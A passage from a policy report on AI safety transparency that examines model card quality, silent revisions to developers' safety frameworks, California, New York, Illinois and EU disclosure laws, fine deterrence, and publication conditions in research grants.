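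Another study from the same year, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), put xAI near the top, with a score of about 80%. Software searched the web for documentation on 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, mentioned or absent. The process cost less than $3 in total. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score, so a company that says nothing about its data can still do well.

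The two xAI scores are compatible because they measure different things, and neither shows that a test was sound. The *Atlas* gives a late card as many points as a punctual one, and it can give full marks to a detailed account of a bad test. It also gives twice as many points for a model's token count (how much text it can handle) as for red-teaming results, which is debatable. The study is more useful for finding topics that the whole industry neglects. Across the 50 models, documentation lost the most points on deception, followed by hallucinations and child safety.

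Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section titles in the documents they reviewed, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Someone checking cards by hand who looks only for a heading such as "Safety" will miss results filed under another name.

The most recent study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Of the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, but only 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. More popular models were no better documented than the rest, so user demand doesn't seem to push developers to write more.

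Even 75.2% probably overstates how much a reader could use, because the researchers searched for safety-related keywords, and a card can contain them without reporting a test. Many cards included a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone had tested it or when it failed. A keyword count can quickly find cards with nothing on a topic, but someone still has to read the others to see whether they report any tests.

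### Has the text changed?

Readers can check for later changes by downloading every document on the day it appears and computing its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If a later download has a different hash, they can compare the two texts. Readers who didn't save the first copy may never learn that there was another version.

Companies do replace documents without changing the version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its safety framework with a different text, also labelled version 1.1. The new text dropped the words "match or" from the description of the models it covered, so the framework apparently no longer applied to a model that equalled the most advanced ones but did not exceed them.

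Most replacements are harmless. SpaceXAI has published a second file of its Grok 4.5 card that arranges some of the same introductory text differently. A hash would show that the files differ, but someone would have to read them side by side to see whether any results had changed.

A change log makes it easier to compare versions of a document, but readers still need a saved copy. The log for OpenAI's Astra card records that on 9 September the company removed a plot comparing models "to reduce confusion". Readers know that the plot existed, but they need the old version to see it. A model's reported scores can also differ between cards without anyone altering the old card. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the Astra card may differ from the one OpenAI published when it launched Sol.

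Safety frameworks need the closest comparison, because they contain the promises against which readers judge every later card. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, turned this comparison into a measurement. A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Zhu collected the public frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions, from seven of the developers. Anyone can follow the same steps:

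1. List every commitment in the old version, from "must" down to "may".
2. Find each one's counterpart in the new version, and note any commitments that are new.
3. Mark a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firmly it binds, what the developer discloses or what happens after a given result.
4. Read the developer's account of the revision, such as its change log or announcement, and decide whether each material change was announced, partially announced or silent.

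The last step takes the most judgement. These examples from Zhu's data show where the lines fall:

| Classification | What changed | What the developer's account said |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release with safeguards | It gave both the old rule and the new one |
| Partially announced | Microsoft moved its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve | It was "adjusting the update cadence", with no mention that reviews could become rarer |
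| Silent | OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving only an optional clause on outside testing | None of its twelve listed changes mentioned this |

If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, then

strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

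Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account from the developer. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced, with only a vague hint, and 118 were silent. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent, which gives 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts them as announced, which gives 118/392, or 30%.

The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Its 88 material changes therefore have no silent revision rate, so ranking developers by that rate would leave out the one that explained the least. One of those changes affects the check on Grok 4.5. Under xAI's framework until June 2026, a model could be deployed only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The version of 30 June replaced that limit with general wording about acceptable risk. The card for Grok 4.5,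 which xAI launched eight days later, still has a section on a variant of MASK, but the framework no longer gives a limit to compare the score with.

Zhu also found that 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, and when those are included, such changes make up just under half of all material changes. A new commitment to hold meetings doesn't make up for a lost commitment to stop training, but these counts weight the two equally.

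Developers were also vaguer about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the gap nearly disappears (33% and 30%), which suggests that companies often mention the general subject of a weakening without saying that the commitment got weaker. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and the people who write change logs may be more interested in what they added. SB 53's duty to justify revisions does not solve this, because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing every commitment that changed.

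### How far to trust the 64%

Claude Fable 5.1, a language model made by Anthropic, classified all 710 commitments using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and ran several further checks, but no other person classified the commitments independently. The additional classifications also came from Claude models, which may make the same errors. Anthropic's own framework is among those studied.

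Two Claude models other than the original coder also coded a sample of 50. Their agreement with the original coder on whether a change was material was high, at 0.94 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on whether a change was announced was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. Most of the disagreements were about whether an account was clear enough to count as a full announcement. They changed the strict rate on this sample from 58% under the original coding to 52% and 55% under the other two.

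When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because he reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. If all the changes in one section of a framework count as a single change, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu's finding that developers fail to clearly announce many material changes is therefore better supported than any exact percentage.

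### A worked example, from version 3.0 to 3.1

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 is small enough to check by hand. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found that Anthropic had kept 56 and made five material changes, weakening four commitments and adding one.

Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, along with a version-history entry and a change log inside the document. The redline shows all five changes. In the version-history entry and change log, Anthropic clearly identified only three. It mentioned the use of internal feedback on risk reports without saying whether that commitment became stronger or weaker, and it left out a change to the rule for deciding when a risk report must cover an internal model.

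| Account of the revision | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the redline | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0/5 = 0% | 0/5 = 0% |
| Without the redline | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 40% | 1/5 = 20% |

With only five changes, reclassifying one moves a rate by 20 points, so this is too small a revision to rank companies on. The 0% is also slightly generous, because the redline marked 15 passages, six of them purely editorial, and did not show which of the rest mattered. For two of the five changes, Anthropic never said whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Readers are still much better off with a redline than without one. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest, in which 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading.

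### When a company announces that it has dropped a promise

Version 3.0, from February 2026, also removed Anthropic's pledge to pause training. In the previous version, Anthropic promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and established that it was sufficient. ASL-3 was the company's name for that higher level of protection.

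Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic therefore no longer has to pause when its security isn't ready if a rival has an equally capable model.

Anthropic explained this change at length, saying it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable". There is a reasonable case for that, since a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, and a promise it would break under pressure could mislead the people who rely on it. Zhu correctly counted the change as announced, so it doesn't raise the silent revision rate. Readers therefore can't tell from a low rate whether the important commitments survived.

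Anthropic had dropped an earlier version of the pledge with less notice. Its first policy included a broad commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. Readers who relied on that account would have missed the change. Readers in 2026 could at least object or take their business elsewhere, but no reader in either year could make Anthropic keep the pause. A customer or funder that depends on such a commitment should copy its exact wording into a contract, so that later policy revisions don't change what the developer is obliged to do.

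## Writing a legal duty to publish

A statute can bind every developer, whereas a contract that repeats a developer's promise protects only one customer. To write the statute, legislators must define in advance which companies and models it covers, what triggers publication, what the document must contain, how a developer may revise its commitments, and the penalty for a breach. A company that wants to disclose less can look for loopholes in each definition.

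California, New York and Illinois have made nearly the same decisions. New York's legislature passed a stricter RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the third state law built on the same template.

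The European Union combines a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* explains that companies can sign the code to show that they meet the Act's obligations. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

The state columns below follow the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

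| Choice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Developer | Anyone training a frontier model; "large" if revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same | Any provider of a covered model, whatever its revenue |
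| Model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumed covered above 10^25 operations; regulators can add smaller models |
| Event | Giving outsiders a new or "substantially modified" model, except mainly to develop or evaluate it | Same | Same, but research is also excepted | Placing the model on the EU market |
| Deadline | On or before deployment | Same | Same | Report to the regulator by market launch |
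| Content | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and results | Same, but the framework must go into "detail" | Same, but the summaries must be machine-readable | Full report to the regulator; public summary where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Revision | Yearly review; material changes published with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Yearly review; change log explaining how and why |
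| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own. The risk summaries in those reports describe assessments made under the framework, which isn't compulsory until 2028. A developer that launches a model in 2027 could therefore argue that it has nothing to summarise yet.

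### Which developer and which model?

A company can estimate the computing power for a model before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The trade association CCIA objects that small companies can build models with similar capabilities and risks to large developers' models.

Outsiders can't measure the total computing power used to train a model, and SB 53's definition may leave some of it out. Suppose Larch, the invented company, trains a huge model and keeps it for internal use, but has it write training data for a smaller model, which Larch trains with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention computing power that another model uses to write training data. Larch is still a frontier developer because of the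 first model, but the model it sells is arguably not a frontier model and so needs no transparency report, even if it learned most of its abilities from the first model.

The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and would cover the smaller model. Regulators there can also designate a model below the threshold if it poses a systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Designation makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether it is covered, but it lets regulators respond to unforeseen workarounds. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes once a year instead, but closing a gap requires another statute.

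The revenue threshold creates a different gap because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If Larch earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, it does not become a large developer until January 2028. If it launches a model in March 2027, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and supported languages, but the report can leave out every safety test.

Splitting Larch into several companies wouldn't lower the revenue that counts, since the law adds up the revenue of all businesses under common control. But a cloud company that funds Larch without controlling it isn't an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count. A legislature could reach fast-growing companies sooner by also covering any company whose quarterly revenue passes $125 million, one-fourth of the yearly threshold.

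Whether a developer can be fined also depends on its revenue, because the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that launches without any report breaks the law, but these clauses set no fine for it. Legislators may have meant to spare small companies, but a lower fine would have done that while still giving those companies some reason to publish.

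New York originally set a different limit. MultiState reports that the first RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. New York was right to remove the cost test, because computing tends to get cheaper over time and a model of the same size could eventually have dropped out of the law.

### What counts as a release?

Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, whatever the developer calls the release. Google's preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 would have counted as deployment if the laws had been in force and the model had been large enough.

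The exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model is harder to apply. Some exception is needed because, without one, a developer would have to publish its report before outside evaluators could contribute findings. But Larch could offer 300 business customers "evaluation access", ask each for a page of feedback and claim that it has deployed nothing. Illinois also exempts access given mainly for research, so a company could more easily delay its report by calling a release a "research preview".

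A regulator should look at what customers do with the model. If they pay for it or build it into products they sell, evaluation is hardly the main purpose. A new law could make this explicit, for example by limiting the exception to free access for no more than 90 days, with no use in the recipient's own products.

SB 53 sets the deadline at the moment of deployment, so customers may get the report and the model at the same time. Requiring publication a week earlier would give them time to read the report, but it would also reveal the launch timing to rivals. As a compromise, the law could require early publication only when a model has crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, since outsiders have the most to prepare for in those cases.

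Deadlines for incident reports need a different starting event because incidents aren't planned. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its investigation to finish. But both states use California's narrow definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline will rarely apply.

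### When is a model "substantially modified"?

None of the three state laws defines "substantially modified." Each requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, which lets the developer set the test for its own duty. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they may have no written test.

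There is good reason to exempt small changes, because developers update models constantly and a new report for every minor correction would bury the important ones. But a company can exploit this exemption by splitting a large change into many small ones. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larch, has a framework that requires a new report when a version scores more than 5 points higher than the previous version on a test of dangerous biology. If Larch releases five updates, each scoring 4 points higher than the last, the score can rise from 40 to 60 without Larch ever owing a report.

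The developer may also change something other than the model. If Larch switches off a filter that blocks dangerous requests, the model's weights stay the same, and Larch could argue that it hasn't modified the model. But switching off the filter could make a bigger difference to users than any model update would.

A clause like this would deal with both problems:

> A developer must publish a new report before releasing a version that, compared with the last version covered by a report, scores more than 5 points higher on any dangerous-capability test, can use a new type of tool, or has a safeguard removed or weakened.

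Larch would then need a report at its second update, when the total gain reached 8 points. The figure of 5 is only an illustration, and a regulator would need to set it separately for each test.

CCIA complains that the law does not clearly relieve the original developer of responsibility for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. SB 53's computing total includes modifications that "the developer applies", which suggests that other companies' changes don't count toward the original developer's total. Still, one sentence assigning the new report to whoever made the changes would settle the matter.

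### How little can a report contain?

Every frontier developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. This is mostly information that a company would put on a sales page. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps taken under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

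A large developer determined to reveal nothing could try this:

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risks under our framework. The results were within acceptable limits. A third party took part in the assessment. We also completed the other steps our framework requires.

The passage mentions all four required topics. California's attorney general could reply that "within acceptable limits" is a conclusion, not a summary of results. That is the better reading, since the law lists the assessments and their results separately, but it sets no minimum level of detail. Arguing over what counts as a summary would take much longer than showing that a box on a form was left empty.

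New York and Illinois only partly improve on this. New York requires detail in the framework, but its transparency report provision uses California's wording. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, which would help anyone comparing dozens of models, but a phrase like "within acceptable limits" is just as uninformative in a machine-readable format.

The EU relies more on private disclosure. Under the transparency chapter of its Code of Practice, signatories keep documentation for at least ten years, supply it to the regulator on request and normally answer companies building on the model within 14 days. The code only recommends making that documentation public, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It requires a separate public summary of a model's risks only where the summary helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company can argue that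 its summary wouldn't help.

A stronger rule would list the fields a developer must publish for each danger threshold in its framework: the name and version of the test, the number of attempts, the settings, the score, the threshold and the decision.

The usual objection to such a list is that it goes out of date, which is a good reason to put it in a form that a regulator can revise every year rather than in the statute. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. New York allows for updates by letting the office that administers the RAISE Act make rules under it and consider additional publication requirements where they would help safety and transparency.

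### Holding a developer to its own framework

SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, cybersecurity, incidents and the risks of internal use. The law does not set a maximum level of danger for a model or specify which tests developers must run. A developer violates the law if it breaks its framework, even if no legislator would have thought to require the commitment it broke.

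Requiring publication turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without asking legislators to design safety tests. It also suits companies that already have frameworks. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major developers already claim to follow, which puts their competitors under the same obligation. Legislatures could pass such a requirement, since CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while more modest ones, closer to existing industry practice, became law.

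The weakness is that a precise promise is easier to break. Compare two frameworks:

> **Larch:** Before every launch, we test whether the model helps biology graduates plan a dangerous experiment. If it raises their pass rate by more than 15 percentage points, we do not launch until our filter blocks at least 95% of test requests.

> **Birch:** Before launch, we conduct appropriate evaluations and apply proportionate safeguards.

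Suppose two invented companies, Larch and Birch, both launch a model without running a biology test. Larch had promised to run the test before launch, so the attorney general can prove a breach by showing that no test took place by that date. Birch had promised only "appropriate" tests, so the attorney general would need experts to testify that a biology test was appropriate, and Birch would hire others to disagree. Larch faces the greater risk of a fine even though its promise was more useful, so a lawyer would advise it to write vaguer promises, as Birch did.

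One recent revision fits this prediction, because xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty six months after SB 53 took effect. But one example can't show that the law caused the change, and developers were weakening their frameworks before any statute applied to them.

Defenders of the law reply first that Birch's framework may not comply at all. SB 53 requires a description of how the developer defines and assesses its danger thresholds, and Birch has given none. New York's version is stronger here because it requires detail, which Birch's sentence lacks.

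The second reply relies on the ban on false statements, which covers a developer's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk and, for large developers, claims about following their own frameworks. If Birch's chief executive tells a conference that the company tests every model for biological risks, the skipped test makes the statement false, whatever the framework contains. The ban therefore makes it risky for a company to write a vague framework and boast about it, but does little against a company that stays vague everywhere.

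Defenders also point to the rule on revisions. If Larch wants to replace its 15-point threshold with Birch's wording, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Customers and journalists can then ask why the threshold disappeared. This makes weakening a framework more embarrassing, but the law sets no standard for the justification, so "We have adopted a more flexible approach" might be enough. The rule also puts no such pressure on Birch, whose framework was vague from the beginning.

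The rule also has a timing problem. Suppose Larch drops the threshold on 1 March, launches a model on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, but for more than three weeks customers have judged the model against a commitment Larch had already dropped. SB 53 doesn't settle whether an unpublished revision can take effect. A court might sensibly hold Larch to the published version, but a drafter can ensure this by adding that no change takes effect until the developer publishes it. The EU code's change log would help too, because a developer has to explain how the framework changed as well as why.

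Overall, the replies are fairly convincing about companies that abandon a precise commitment, but weak about companies that never make one. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is similarly lukewarm about SB 53, finding only partial or vague alignment with ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. Those principles are a slightly unfair test for a law that the Assembly committee's own analysis calls a "very light-touch approach", but the vagueness is a problem for anyone who has to enforce it.

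The best fix is to require a minimum level of precision, so that for each danger threshold the framework names a test, a result that would cross the threshold, and the action that follows. Developers would still choose all three. A company could choose an absurdly high result, but readers could see this and compare it with the results its rivals chose. California could still require more precision, since Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

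### When is the fine worth paying?

As with Larch's late system card, a fine deters when its expected cost exceeds the gain. If a regulator can punish several violations at once, the condition becomes

*p* × *n* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *n* the number of violations, *F* the fine for each and *G* the gain.

Suppose Birch has yearly revenue of $20 billion. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of that, while the EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. A fixed fine also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest company it covers. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue, 40 times Birch's share.

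The expected fines below use the legal maximums. The chances and the number of violations are invented.

| Chance of a penalty | SB 53, one violation | SB 53, ten violations | New York or Illinois, ten violations | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 million | $1 million | $2.8 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $0.5 million | $5 million | $14 million | $300 million |
| 90% | $0.9 million | $9 million | $25.2 million | $540 million |

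The New York and Illinois figures assume a $1 million fine for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's cap as $1 million per violation, but the amended text allows $3 million for "subsequent" violations. It's unclear whether the other nine would count as "subsequent" if they were found in the same investigation as the first.

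Suppose, again with invented figures, that Birch's report will be 20 days late and that each day's delay to the launch would cost it $2 million. Launching without waiting for the report would save Birch $40 million. If the chance of a penalty were 50%, California would need to prove more than 80 violations to deter Birch, while New York or Illinois would need to prove 28. The EU's maximum fine would be enough to deter it if the chance of a penalty were about 7%.

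New York's legislature originally chose much larger fines. According to CCIA, the first version of the RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. With those fines and a 50% chance of a penalty, the expected fines for four violations would have been enough to deter Birch.

The maximum fine depends on the number of violations, but the state laws don't explain how to count them. A missing report could be one violation, four if each missing summary counts separately, or 20 if each day does. A lawyer for Birch would argue for one. Judges may also impose far less than the maximum, because the fine depends on how severe the violation was.

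The EU's $600 million figure is the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act, and the code is voluntary. If Birch failed to publish a summary that only the code mentions, the Commission would have to show that the omission also breached the Act before fining it. The threat of such a fine is more credible when a company refuses to give the regulator its documents.

A daily fine would remove the argument over counting. If Birch gains *g* for each day it delays the report and has a probability *p* of being fined *f* for that day, the fine deters when *p* × *f* > *g*, however long the delay lasts. With *g* at $2 million and an even chance of a penalty, the daily fine would have to exceed $4 million, about 7% of Birch's daily revenue. Legislators would do better to set the fine as a share of revenue, so that it grows with the company.

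New York and Illinois do have a daily fine, but it applies to a different document, a disclosure statement that identifies a large developer's owners and contacts. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing one. This is worded like a licensing requirement, but the specified penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The daily fines would cost Birch $365,000 over a full year. Almost every company will file anyway, since the form is easy to complete and reveals little. The same fine would do almost nothing to make a company publish a damaging safety report.

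Unlike these fines, a rule that keeps the model off the market until the report is public stops Birch from gaining $40 million by launching first. Suppose Birch could have finished the report on time by hiring extra staff for $3 million. Under SB 53, with an even chance of a single fine, paying an expected $0.5 million is cheaper than hiring them. If the launch has to wait for the report, spending $3 million saves Birch $40 million, so it hires the staff months in advance. Even a two-day delay would cost more than the staff. But a delayed launch also hurts customers in a way the fine doesn't, because they lose 20 days of a possibly useful product.

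This calculation leaves out reputation, which probably explains why most developers publish something on time even where the fines are tiny. Reputation is less of a deterrent when a company publishes on time but leaves out a bad result, because nobody notices the omission. Suppose that reporting a failed safety test would cost Birch $100 million in contracts, and that Birch has a 5% chance of being caught if it omits the test. Even at the EU's maximum, the expected fine is only $30 million. The chance of detection would have to rise to about 17% before the fine deterred Birch.

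Larger fines can't make up for such a low chance of detection unless they become enormous, so someone has to be able to find the omission. Illinois's auditors may help, and so may employees, since the people who ran the failed test know about it. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation by the developer if they tell the attorney general about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. But only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so Birch may never have to pay if that office has no time for the case.

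## Attaching publication conditions to grants, contracts and computing power

A funder can enforce a publication condition by withholding the next payment, whereas California's attorney general has to go to court to collect a fine. Withholding works only while the funder still has something the recipient wants, so the date of the last payment matters as much as the wording of the condition.

### How a funder makes publication bind

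The condition starts as a clause in the grant agreement or contract. A funder paying for tests of a model's safeguards could write:

> The recipient will publish the full results, including negative and incomplete ones, at a permanent public web address by 30 September. The report will give the settings and the number of attempts for every test. The funder will pay the final 10% of the grant within 14 days of receiving the address, whatever the results show. This clause continues to apply after the grant ends.

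A fixed publication date stops the recipient from delaying publication by calling the research unfinished. Requiring publication whatever the results show protects the recipient from a funder that dislikes the findings.

There are four common ways to back up such a clause:

| Method | How it works | When it loses its force |
|---|---|---|
| Staged payment | The recipient gets each instalment after delivering a stated piece of work | After the last instalment, which may come before the results are ready |
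| Final sum held back | The funder keeps a share of the money until the report is public | When publishing would cost the recipient more than that share |
| Ineligibility | The recipient can't get another award until it has published | When the recipient doesn't want another award, or the funder isn't offering one |
| Repayment | The funder demands back money it has already paid | When the recipient has spent the money and has no reserves |

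Repayment is often the weakest of these, although it looks like the harshest. Suppose a small research group has spent a £200,000 grant on salaries. Demanding the money back could close the group, and then nobody would write the report. Both sides know this, so the group may not take the threat seriously. A university with reserves could repay, but the funder would still have to demand the money and perhaps sue for it. A holdback avoids these steps because the funder keeps the money unless it decides to pay.

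Barring a grantee from future awards can still work as a penalty after the grant has been paid out, provided that the funder has other awards to offer. AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the web page for an international fund for AI alignment research, says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 but that AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The ban should therefore cover everything the funder offers, because one limited to the next round of the same programme would have had little effect in this case.

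### What happened when the NIH delayed funding

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder of medical research, first asked researchers to deposit their articles in PubMed Central, a free online archive, then required it, and finally added a financial sanction. The request took effect in May 2005. *Instituting Change* (Parthasarathy, 2006) reported that only 4% of grantees were complying a year later. In a survey, 85% of NIH-funded authors had heard of the policy, but only 18% of investigators said they knew a lot about it. Most authors were unsure which version of an article their publisher allowed them to upload.

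In April 2008 the NIH began requiring researchers it funded to deposit their articles within 12 months of publication, according to *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*. Compliance was still low, which researchers blamed on a lack of time, a frustrating deposit process and confusing journal policies. The NIH then began to delay applications and funding for researchers whose publications did not comply. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research*, a review of Canadian research on multiple sclerosis, reports that an average of 5,158 articles were deposited each month in 2012, 7,931 in 2013 and 7,057 in 2014.

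Deposits in 2014 were still 37% above the 2012 level. But these are before-and-after counts with no comparison group, and they don't show what share of the required articles had reached the archive. Some of the jump in 2013 may have come from researchers depositing old articles to release their funding, which would also explain the fall the next year. Nor can the counts separate the effect of the sanction from the effect of any reminders or improvements to the filing system.

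Still, reminders and an archive were probably not enough by themselves. PubMed Central already existed in 2005, and most authors knew about the request. Canada's main health research funder, the CIHR, also had an archive, which closed in 2018 because of low use and high costs. *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research*, which covered 12 funders and almost 1.3 million articles, found that 55% of CIHR-funded research was free to read in 2016. Both the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, required deposit, and the figure for each was 90%.

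The study concluded that funders with low compliance had both less enforcement and less infrastructure, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the low compliance. Wellcome's figure is for a single year and can't show how much withholding payments raised compliance. Journals would also have made some of the articles free to read whatever the funder required.

*Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* found that open access to CIHR-funded studies was lower in 2017 than in 2014, but found no such difference between 2014–2015 and 2016–2017. It suggested exploring three remedies: a database linking grants to publications, immediate deposit, and withholding money. To measure the effect of withholding money, an AI funder could make filing easy for all grantees, send them the same reminders, and add a holdback to a randomly chosen half of the grants.

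### Clinical trials and unwelcome results

Clinical trials resemble AI safety tests more closely than deposited articles do, because a drug company may want to hide a trial in which its drug failed, while researchers who deposit an article have already decided to publish it. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives the deadline for summary results as 12 months after a trial's primary completion date. The NIH adopted a similar policy in 2016 for the trials it funds.

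The best result comes from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, a retrospective study of trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors posted results for all 41 trials subject to the law's requirements, compared with 10 of the 101 trials that predated them. Unfavourable results also became easier to find. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were never published in a journal and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. All six later trials without a positive result were published, one of them with a misleading interpretation.

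Six trials is a very small sample, and every trial in the study supported a drug that won approval. The drug companies needed a regulator's permission to sell their products, so they had much more at stake than a researcher waiting for the last part of a grant.

Compliance looks much worse in broader samples. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* found results online for only 73 of 243 trials (30%), although the law did not cover all of them. In October 2020, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, 30 leading British universities had 1,468 trials without results on the registry more than 395 days after completion. The tracking tool counted only four of them as breaches of the US law. That count is probably far too low, because the tool did not yet reflect a court ruling that extended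 the law to trials from 2007 to 2017.

Much of the gap comes from the law's limited scope. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists early-stage drug trials, behavioural studies and observational studies among the research the law doesn't cover. A funder can avoid this problem by requiring every project it pays for to report results.

Some researchers also evaded the deadline. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues, who found finished trials that researchers had left marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. An AI grant should therefore tie its publication deadline to a calendar date or to an event that the funder records itself.

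Posted results can still be inaccurate. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the two sources for late-stage trials published in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. A funder that receives both a dataset and a paper should check that the main numbers match before it pays the final instalment.

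### Publication clauses in AI safety grants

Some AI safety grants ask for publication in fairly loose terms. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants to a programme offering up to £200,000 per project, says researchers must make "every reasonable effort" to share their findings with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. The clause sets no date. A researcher who submits one paper to one journal and gives up after a rejection could claim to have made a reasonable effort. OpenAI's guidance for its superalignment grants was clearer about timing, saying the company expected grantees to make their results public at the end of the grant.

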